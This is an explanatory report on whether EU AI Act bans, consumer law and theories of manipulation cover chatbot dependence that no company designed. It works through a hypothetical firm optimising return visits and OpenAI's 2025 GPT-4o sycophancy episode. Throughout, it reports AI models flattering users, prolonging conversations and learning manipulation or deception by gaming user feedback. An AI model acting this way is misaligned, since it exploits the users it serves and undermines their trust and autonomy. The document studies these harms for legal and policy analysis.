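# Can manipulation and vulnerability-exploitation rules reach dependence on AI that no one designed?

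## How people can become dependent on an AI system that was not built to cause it

The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that converse in ordinary language and help with many kinds of tasks. The same program can fix a spreadsheet, plan a holiday or talk a person through a divorce. Some users become so dependent on one that they struggle to cut back, and they see less of other people or stop trusting their own judgment. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, as a side effect of training and testing the chatbot to please users and bring them back.

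Rules against manipulation and exploitation bring to mind a person who manipulates or exploits. Whether they also cover dependence that nobody planned depends on the bans in the EU's AI Act, consumer law on deceptive design, and statutes that protect young people online. Much of the relevant law is general. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found no EU legal framework specific to AI companions but thought the AI Act and other general laws might apply.

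### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

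Most of the higher figures in circulation count a broader activity or a narrower population. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult US internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with AI, but that category includes entertainment and relationship advice, according to the university's *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions*. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support or other help with their mental health from it, as have almost half of users in severe psychological distress. The habit is even more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% of the more than 16,000 people aged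 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature's technology commission. A "companion chatbot" is an AI system offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant, but statutes differ on whether a general assistant can be one.

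### What dependence is

A person is dependent on an AI system, as the term is used here, when they find it hard to reduce their reliance on it and that reliance displaces other relationships, activities or judgment. Both conditions are necessary. A short-sighted person finds it hard to give up glasses but is not dependent in this sense, because the glasses displace nothing. Someone who spends every evening for a fortnight chatting with a new app and then stops without difficulty is not dependent either, even though the app displaced other activities.

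For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 regular users of general chatbots in the United States, aged 18 to 25, what dependence meant to them. One participant felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Another turned to chatbots rather than people they knew in real life. A programmer who now reviewed the chatbot's code instead of writing their own felt their ability to write code fading. Only five of the 74 participants who described themselves as dependent used chatbots for companionship, so people can depend on a chatbot without regarding it as a friend.

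Heavy use is a poor measure of dependence. In the same survey, self-described dependents opened a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for everyone else, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. The purpose of use also matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, instructed its automatic classifier not to count gratitude for help, a preference for AI on particular tasks, or even the disclosure of trauma or money worries as attachment or co-dependency, unless the user also showed an emotional need for the AI's responses.

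Psychologists recognise an attachment bond by four markers, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies to chatbots. The person wants to stay close to the other party, feels distress at separation, turns to it for comfort, and draws from it the security to go out and do other things. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns against inferring attachment from high engagement alone. The fourth marker counts against dependence, because a bond that helps someone do other things displaces little of the rest of their life. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which tracked each week how sad people felt when their conversations with an AI ended, also notes that growing attachment is not necessarily a cause for concern, because healthy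 human relationships deepen too.

Displacement is the harder part to establish. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, felt sad about venting to an AI because they had no one else to talk to. The chatbot may have replaced that person's friends, or the person may already have had none, and the two cases look the same to an outside observer.

Researchers have not settled on a measure of dependence on AI. Many look for tolerance and withdrawal, as in addiction medicine, although the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a strict notion of emotional dependence that involves craving, submission and self-deception. Such thresholds may miss some dependent people. Milton and colleagues gave their participants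 several existing questionnaires, and the 74 who called themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the items meant to detect dependence. Those 74 were a quarter of the sample, but that fraction cannot be generalized to the public because the researchers recruited regular users through an intern newsletter and a paid-survey site. Measures may also count people who are not dependent, and Milton and colleagues caution against treating ordinary habits as an illness.

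### How ratings and return visits select for it

A company building a chatbot first trains a large language model, a program that predicts text, on an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. Engineers tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several measures, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Before launch, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the existing one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, stated preferences and patterns of use.

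An optimisation signal is a measured quantity that training or product testing pushes up, such as user ratings, session length or return visits. These signals mostly record what a user does at the time. Someone who has just shown a chatbot their business plan may well click thumbs-up for praise and thumbs-down for a list of flaws, and if the business later fails, the ratings won't reflect it. Training on those ratings then makes praise more likely. Engineers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The same process can make replies warmer and less likely to end the conversation. A reply that closes with a question tends to draw another message, while a goodbye draws none, so a test that rewards continued use will favour the question. JCOTS lists both sycophancy and the prolonging of conversations among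 the design features that may contribute to emotional harm, and adds that such harm can arise without developers intending it.

People also come back to a tool because it works. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's interest in return visits by saying that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A company that ignored return visits would have little idea whether it was helping people, but each visit adds the same amount to the total whether the user is satisfied or cannot stay away.

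In a hypothetical case, a company runs a general chatbot with 10 million users. Every month it tests a new version against the current one and keeps whichever scores higher on thumbs-up ratings and on 30-day return, the share of users still coming back after thirty days. No company document mentions attachment. Yet after a couple of years, some users rely on the chatbot heavily, consulting it before every decision and letting friendships lapse.

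Suppose that one month's new version makes no difference to 99% of users. The other 1% are 100,000 lonely or anxious people, and its warmer replies raise their 30-day return rate from 50% to 90%. Overall return rises by 0.4 percentage points, or 40,000 people. If ratings also hold up, the new version wins the test. The product team sees a small improvement in an average, and won't learn that the whole gain came from 1% of users unless someone breaks the figure down by group. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 40,000 are dependent and how many merely found the assistant kinder. The next month's test starts from the warmer version. If dependence follows, it is undesigned dependence, because the system's optimisation produced it without anyone at the company aiming at it.

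Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested a handful on users. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too prone to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the test results, and began withdrawing it three days later amid complaints about its flattery.

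OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The version was in general use too briefly to show that it made anyone dependent. The episode does show that a flattering model can pass a large company's checks because users approve of it, even when the company did not set out to build one. The pressure to flatter has limits, though, since many users complained once the flattery became obvious. Milder sycophancy has persisted. A 2026 Anthropic study, quoted on software developer Willison's weblog, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of its chatbot's conversations about relationships.

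OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. If all 10 million of the invented chatbot's users were active in a given week, the same share would be 15,000 people. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because attachment is not the same as dependence.

### States of mind and proof

Legal systems often make liability depend on what the responsible person had in mind. Most cases involve one of four states of mind, and small changes to the invented example show how they differ.

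- *Purpose* means that the company wanted the result. A manager notices that lonely users return most and orders a version that will deepen their reliance.
- *Knowledge* means that the company did not want the result but was aware that it would follow. The support desk reports every month that users are begging for help to stop, the managers accept that the next version will add to their number, and they release it.
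- *Negligence* means that the company was unaware, but a reasonably careful company in its place would have found out and acted. Nobody reads the complaints or runs a test that competitors run as a matter of routine.
- *None of these* applies where even reasonable care would not have revealed the problem, as might be true of the first company to sell such a product.

Many criminal codes insert recklessness, the conscious taking of a serious and unjustified risk, between knowledge and negligence.

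In the example, the lack of any mention in the company's documents counts against purpose but leaves the other possibilities open, because people can know things they never write down. The OpenAI episode is harder to classify. Staff had flagged the flattery before launch, which is evidence that the company knew about sycophancy but much weaker evidence that it knew about dependence. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process still had none three years later, which is relevant to negligence. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If a court accepted that the harm was foreseen and not just foreseeable, the case against OpenAI would move from negligence towards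 recklessness or knowledge.

Whether such facts count in a case depends on the burden and standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established, and it usually falls on whoever brings the case. The standard of proof is how convinced the court or authority must be to accept a fact as proven. Criminal courts in the United States and England require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while their civil courts generally ask only whether the fact is more likely than not. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the monthly updates caused a certain user's dependence. That would be enough to prove causation in an ordinary civil claim but far too little for a criminal conviction. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses even the civil claim. That side would normally be the user or the regulator, but the company holds the test results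 that could settle the question.

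## Whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator

A company's state of mind matters in court only if the rule requires one, and philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether a rule against manipulation must. The invented company with 10 million users is a good test of their answers. It wanted users to come back and never wanted them to become dependent, but its monthly updates left some of them unable to cut down their use.

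### Hidden purposes

In an influential account of online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides (quoted in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023). Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, which makes open threats. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

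The invented company meets only part of this definition. Its users don't know that the chatbot's warmth survived because it brought people back. But nobody at the company set out to exploit loneliness, so on this account it did not manipulate its lonely users. Seeking more return visits would not count as manipulation either, because most people assume that a business wants them back, and that aim involves no plan to exploit a weakness. Defenders could loosen the account to cover any practice that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Whether the company manipulated its users would then depend on what it ought to have known.

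In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that people can manipulate others openly. In one example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee keeps offering drinks to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, without concealing the hope that a relapse will cost the colleague a promotion. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would end once the victim saw through it, and governments might then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. On that view, a notice telling the chatbot's users that the company chose these replies because they bring people back would end the manipulation, even if no user found it easier to stop.

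### Indifference to reasons

In Klenk's alternative account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its makers chose them to increase use no matter what, but not if they chose them to show users why meditating is worthwhile.

That definition still requires someone with an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, relaxed this requirement so that the influence still can't be accidental, but no one has to intend it if it has a function. A video recommender can have the function of keeping people watching, whatever its engineers intended, and it doesn't check whether a viewer has any reason to watch the next video.

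By this standard, the invented company does manipulate its users. The warmer replies are in the product because they raised the scores, and the test didn't measure whether users had good reason to return. But an update that only corrected spreadsheet errors would also seem to count as manipulation if the company kept it solely because more people came back.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) starts instead from the person affected. It holds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology without intentions can contribute to an injustice. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife because Iago has tricked him into believing her unfaithful. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, he would not be a victim of manipulation. Similarly, a user who lets friendships lapse after months of warm replies from a chatbot is manipulated only if the company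 denied them something it owed, perhaps honest advice or attention to signs of distress. This makes the account narrower, but it depends on a view of what chatbot companies owe their users, which people look to the law to settle.

### Incentives in place of intent

Carroll and colleagues, who are mostly computer scientists, looked for terms that engineers could test. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

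A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Engineers can look for such an incentive by diagramming how the system's actions lead to its reward. If a route passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. In the invented case, warm replies lead to attachment, attachment to return visits, and return visits to victory in the monthly test. The period over which a company measures success also matters, because nobody becomes addicted in a single exchange, but a habit that forms over weeks will raise a 30-day score. Carroll and colleagues add that repeated retraining and adjustment may push a product towards long-term manipulation even when each round optimises only a short-term measure.

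A system may never act on an incentive, so having one does not amount to intent. Carroll and colleagues would say that a system intends something if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. They use intent in this sense to distinguish systematic patterns from flukes, without attributing consciousness to the system. One approach they discuss is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

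The hypothetical chatbot would probably fail this test because, once trained, it stays warm regardless of how many people return the next month. The company's procedure as a whole would pass, because if curt replies had brought more people back, the company would have kept the curt version after its monthly test. Any planning happens in the cycle of testing and release, which people at the company set up and could have set up differently. The incentive is therefore good evidence of why the product changed, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted the result.

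Covertness, the third dimension, is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence. Harm is harder to define. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues consider, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Whether the warmer chatbot harms a lonely user may then depend on whether it is compared with last month's version, a rival's product or no chatbot at all.

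Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation. Including intent in the definition requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Without intent, the definition would also cover a system that did something harmful once while trying actions at random. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) nevertheless relies on incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the word "purposefully" in the draft Act's ban on manipulation.

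### Reasonable care instead of intent

The law does not always require proof of actual intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI programs to agents who act on someone else's behalf and create risks, but have no intentions of their own. They recommend two methods that courts already use with people and companies. The first ascribes intent to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second applies an objective standard. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the test would be whether those who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

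They justify this by arguing that rules about what a defendant actually thought exist mainly to protect human freedom. People may keep quiet if they could be sued for an innocent mistake, so a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A program has no freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit cannot stop it from speaking.

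Liability can still frighten the people who make the program. A company that risked liability for every attachment might make its chatbot cold, which would hurt users who benefit from its warmth. Ayres and Balkin consider the audience's interests, and reply that defamation law does not excuse a malicious falsehood just because listeners want to hear it. The comparison is less convincing for a friendly reply that helps most of its readers and harms a few. Their two worked examples are defamation and copyright, so applying their proposal to dependence would extend it beyond the cases they examine.

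If a court took that step, it would ask whether the invented company should have foreseen that selecting for return visits could make some people dependent, and what a careful company would have done about it. A careful company might have broken down the return rate by group, if it could identify lonely and anxious users. The invented company might argue that nobody could have predicted how a change of tone would lead to dependence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, rejects that kind of argument because a harm can be foreseeable even if the path to it was novel or obscure.

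Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that those who deny AI has intentions, including Ayres and Balkin, underestimate how far the law already separates intent from anyone's inner thoughts. Courts can convict corporations, which have no minds, and US statutes recognise contracts that software forms without human review. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. The choice between ascribing intent and requiring reasonable care matters most where a statute expressly requires intent. Ascribed intent might satisfy such a statute, whereas a court that required only reasonable care would in effect be rewriting it.

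An objective standard makes the company answerable for carelessness, which may be all an injured user needs. But it doesn't settle whether the company manipulated anyone, and a ban on manipulation still has to specify what kind of influence it covers.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

Many rules also depend on who is vulnerable. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (forthcoming 2027) observe in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that the law protects people by group, capacity or context, as with children or people buying goods. These categories must be known in advance. A fixed category such as age has practical advantages, because a company can try to check it beforehand and a court can tell who falls within it.

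Teo and colleagues argue that companion chatbots can also create vulnerability, which they call "emergent" because it develops through continued interaction. A chatbot that agrees with everything becomes an echo chamber for one person, and some users start looking after its supposed needs at their own expense. The company can then change or withdraw the companion at any time, and doing so has distressed users.

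The 100,000 lonely or anxious users in the invented case were vulnerable before the update. But a 45-year-old with a steady job and plenty of friends might use the chatbot first for work emails, then for family quarrels, and after a year be unable to make a decision without it. This person would have belonged to no protected category at the start and might still belong to none. But a further increase in the chatbot's warmth could affect them far more than it would have a year earlier.

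The argument becomes circular if dependence is both the vulnerability and the harm. Tracking the order of events avoids this. An update that makes a self-reliant person dependent creates a vulnerability, and a later update that makes it harder for them to leave exploits it. A regulator would need evidence from both points in time. Companies might have to look for signs of dependence in private conversations, which would take away some of their users' privacy. Teo and colleagues call for long-term research into how these vulnerabilities arise and what risks they carry.

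They also point out that users' feedback helps to train a chatbot's apparent empathy, which makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible. They are right about where the warmth comes from, but the developer, not the users, decided to turn thumbs-up clicks into a training target.

### Would every popular product be manipulative?

If manipulation does not require intent, the word "manipulative" could cover almost anything people like. It could apply to a novelist who ends chapters on cliffhangers, or a baker who adjusts recipes until customers come back. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program would be useless if it did not change what students believe, and the students may have asked for that change.

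Klenk accepts that many commercial dealings would count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents, for example, often steer young children without explaining their reasons. This reply may be enough to defend a philosophical definition, but a legislature can hardly ban a practice while conceding that much of it is harmless. Klenk later acknowledged that avoiding too broad a label for generative AI remains a key challenge.

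A better reply is to add other conditions when removing the intent requirement. If manipulation must be both covert and harmful, the maths program does not count, because its students know what it is for and benefit from it. A standard of reasonable care would also limit the rule's reach. Ayres and Balkin compare a badly designed AI program to a defective product, for which courts weigh risk against usefulness, and the baker is unlikely to be liable under that test. Financial law offers a partial precedent for removing intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, worries instead that the EU's ban on manipulative AI covers too little because it rests on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will.

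Suppose the invented company releases two updates, one that corrects spreadsheet formulas and one that makes replies warmer, and each raises the overall return rate by the same amount. Both do equally well on the monthly test, and a definition based only on why the company kept them cannot distinguish them. But people come back for correct formulas because the formulas are useful, while some of the lonely users come back for the warmer replies because they now find it hard to stay away. A rule that does not require intent can exclude the spreadsheet update only if its extra conditions take account of harm or of people's ability to choose.

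### Aiming to influence and aiming to harm

A legislature can drop the requirement of an intent to harm but still require a technique aimed at influencing people. The invented company meant no harm, but it did aim to influence behaviour, because it released whichever version brought more people back. Suppose instead that the warmer replies were an accidental by-product of a security fix, which the company released without measuring return visits. Users might become just as dependent, although nobody had tried to influence them and no test had selected the warmth for its effect. A rule that requires an aimed technique would not apply to this company. An effect-based rule might, because a practice can break such a rule through its effects, whatever its maker intended.

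The original example is harder because the company wanted return visits, but nobody there chose warmth to get them. The warm replies count as aimed at influence if it is enough that a test selected them for that effect, as Klenk's functional account suggests, but not if a person must have chosen them in order to influence users.

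## What the EU AI Act's two bans require

The EU's AI Act combines the two kinds of rule. Its ban on manipulation covers only certain techniques, including "purposefully" manipulative ones, but once a technique qualifies, an authority can rely on its effect on people's behaviour instead of proving that the company intended that effect. This combination causes much of the difficulty in applying the ban to dependence that no one designed.

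The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems that companies sell, give away or use in the European Union, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits, including harmful manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The main official guide to them is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the guidelines that February and formally adopted them in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are meant to help authorities and companies but do not bind them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean.

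### The elements of each ban

| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
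| Harm | Significant harm to someone, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

An authority must establish all four elements and a plausible causal link from the method, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, tells companies the same about point (a) in *Prohibited practices*.

The conduct element should be easy to prove against the invented company. The bans cover general-purpose chatbots as well as single-task systems, and a provider (a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must keep complying as it updates the system. The Act exempts research and development before release, but the European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The company therefore could not defend a trial of warmer replies on live users by calling it research.

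### How the wording on intent changed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal made both bans depend on purpose. Point (a) covered subliminal techniques, and point (b) covered the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, but each applied only to conduct undertaken "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. The invented company would have had a simple defence, because it wanted return visits and nobody there wanted to impair anyone's choices.

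The European Parliament's 2023 amendments removed that defence. The new wording of point (a), as given in the law firm Taylor Wessing's April summary, *AI Act* (2023), covers techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. It also added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, and replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". The final Act kept the objective-or-effect test in both points. A later change slightly favours companies, because harm that has not yet happened must now be "reasonably likely" rather than just "likely", as in the 2023 draft.

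Both bans can therefore apply when an AI system has the effect of distorting behaviour, as under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and is likely to cause harm. The European Commission confirms that intent to distort behaviour is enough to meet the first condition but is not required. In one of its examples, a provider designs a well-being chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even if the provider intended none of this.

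### What "purposefully" still requires

The same amendments added the word "purposefully", which could undo much of what they changed. If a technique is purposefully manipulative only when a person chose it in order to manipulate, the words "or the effect" would help an authority in few cases. One might be a company that writes guilt-inducing goodbye messages to get more replies to a survey, and finds that some users can no longer bring themselves to leave. The company chose to use guilt but didn't intend that result. In the invented case, nobody chose warmth in order to manipulate, so on this reading this part of point (a) would not apply.

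The European Commission avoids that outcome by looking for the purpose in the technique. Its guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that are designed to undermine people's autonomy and free choice, or that "objectively aim" to influence them in that way. The guidelines add that the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended them to. Citing Carroll and colleagues, they say a system may learn manipulation from training data that contain many instances of it. It may also learn it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, because manipulative answers can "game" the feedback. A model that gets thumbs-up clicks by flattering people does something very similar, so this passage comes close to describing what happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

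Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental", and the invented company might argue that warmth is a by-product of building a helpful assistant. That would be a fair description of replies that became warmer because of a security fix, but a poor one of replies that passed a monthly test because they brought people back. The company would have trouble using the exception anyway, because it took no precautions against dependence. On the Commission's reading, "purposefully" is close to the standard of reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin recommend, although in ordinary English, acting purposefully means more than being careless.

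The Court of Justice might reject this reading. The legislators could have left out the word "purposefully", and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. But if the ban covered only deliberate manipulation, the words "or the effect" would add little, and companies could avoid liability by letting training produce techniques that no designer would put in writing. The argument about avoiding liability is stronger for chatbots trained on user feedback, because their makers leave much of the choice of technique to training.

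An authority may be able to avoid the dispute by alleging deception, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and reads "purposefully" as not applying to them. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information that aims to deceive people, or has that effect, and influences their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance. An allegation of deception fits sycophancy better than warmth. A chatbot that calls a hopeless business plan excellent has given its user misleading information, whereas one that is always pleased to hear from the user may have said nothing false. Even for sycophancy, the company could point to the Commission's lenient treatment of incidental falsehoods when a provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards.

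Subliminal techniques are the least promising basis for applying the bans to dependence that no one designed. These techniques influence people without their noticing, for example through images that flash by too quickly to register. A chatbot user can read every word of a warm reply, which makes it harder to call subliminal, although the Commission's examples include altering users' sense of time in a way that causes "impatience and dependence".

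### Distortion and persuasion

The European Commission understands material distortion as a substantial effect on behaviour. Under point (a), the technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, and lead them to behave or decide differently than they otherwise would have. To make an informed decision, people must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour.

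That last item helps an authority in a dependence case, because the invented company's users do not know that its tests favoured replies that kept people coming back. But users can be uninformed without being less able to decide. The Act also refers to "a decision", and dependence usually develops through hundreds of small ones, such as opening the app again or putting off a call to a friend. The Commission's phrase "to behave in a way or to take a decision" covers such habits more easily than the Act's wording. The Commission also accepts that distortion need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that the system can cause it, and it mentions addiction-like behaviour as a case in which the timing of the harm does not matter.

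The outcome of a case could depend on which users an authority considers. As in consumer law, it normally considers the average member of the affected group. The average effect on the invented company's 10 million users would be almost zero, because the warmer version made no difference to 99% of them. The Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals instead where the average is a poor guide, for instance because the manipulation is personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. Without that option, a product that severely harmed a small minority could fall outside the ban.

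The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh the information. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A language-learning app may also use subliminal techniques if it tells users about them and they freely agree. Advertising and other common commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves, so wanting customers to return is not enough to break the rule.

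A notice about how a company's chatbot selects its replies would help the company argue that it is persuading users rather than manipulating them, but it would not be a complete defence. The ban can still apply when people know about the influence but cannot resist it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes this point about subliminal techniques, and the Commission extends it to manipulative techniques generally. This matters for dependence because many people who cannot stop using a chatbot know that they use it too much.

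### When harm is significant

The Act does not define significant harm. *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or financial interests. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission also counts cumulative effects. It accepts that psychological harm may build up over time without being obvious at first, and that it is harder to measure than other kinds. An authority therefore does not have to trace the harm to a single conversation.

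The Commission also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so trivial harms to many people do not add up to a significant one. If 100,000 people each lose ten minutes of sleep a week, it's doubtful that anyone has suffered significant harm. The harm is much more likely to qualify if 500 people stop seeing their friends and develop depression, even if they are a tiny fraction of users.

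Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. The Commission uses it to illustrate psychological harm under point (a). The second app also has human-like features, responds to emotion and makes users more engaged, but it falls outside the bans because it uses no other manipulative practices in a way that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment and dependency. The two apps could look much the same at release, and a company might find out which one it had built only from the effects on its users.

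The examples leave it unclear whether dependence is itself a significant harm. In the first, dependence leads to something worse. In the second, the Commission mentions it alongside serious psychological and physical harm, as though it might be enough. The Commission is clearer about children. It lists the displacement of sleep, physical play and face-to-face contact among the long-term consequences of addictive AI services for them, which closely matches the displacement half of this report's definition of dependence. It gives no similar list for adults, so an authority acting on behalf of an adult would be wise to prove a recognised medical or financial consequence, such as depression, insomnia or debt, and to present dependence as its cause.

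### Whether the system caused it

Many people who depend on a chatbot were unhappy before they started using it, and any company facing a case would point this out. The European Commission, drawing on *Recital 29*, disregards harm from factors outside the system that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. Its example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider does not know about.

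This protects the invented company from responsibility for a particular user's divorce, but less from responsibility for how its chatbot treats divorced people in general. With 10 million users, the company can be certain that some are recently bereaved, isolated or anxious, even if it doesn't know which ones. An authority could argue that the warmer replies, which the company controlled, turned a foreseeable weakness into dependence. That argument would fail for a user whose isolation would have deepened just as much without the chatbot.

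The Commission also considers it particularly relevant whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, so carelessness matters even though the rule does not require intent. The standard is objective and refers to technical and scientific criteria, so a provider gains nothing by investigating risks less than its competitors do. Foreseeability can also help a provider that released a feature before researchers had linked it to dependence. The provider could argue that no amount of care would have revealed the risk, although this defence weakens as research accumulates.

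### Whether loneliness or grief counts

Point (b) protects only people whose vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For them, it looks better suited to dependence than point (a), because it does not contain the word "purposefully" or require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

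Loneliness is not on that list, and the Commission expressly excludes it. The Commission takes "specific" to refer to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty, ethnic or religious minorities, or refugees. "Grievances or loneliness" do not qualify because anyone may experience them. The guidelines do not mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it, since almost everyone loses someone.

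Some lonely people are protected because of their age or a disability. Everyone under 18 is covered, and the Commission regards children as particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. Long-term mental impairments can count as disabilities, so a person with chronic depression may qualify, but someone who feels low for a month does not. Older people are covered if their vulnerability results from their age. If an 80-year-old widower is drawn to a chatbot because his wife has died, and not because age has affected his judgement, the company could argue that a 40-year-old widower would have reacted the same way.

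An authority must also show exploitation. The Commission defines this as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way, which does not seem to require intent. But its examples suggest a narrower reading. An app that disabled people cannot use does not exploit them, because it does not target their disability. A system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either. It does if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, is aware that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to correct it.

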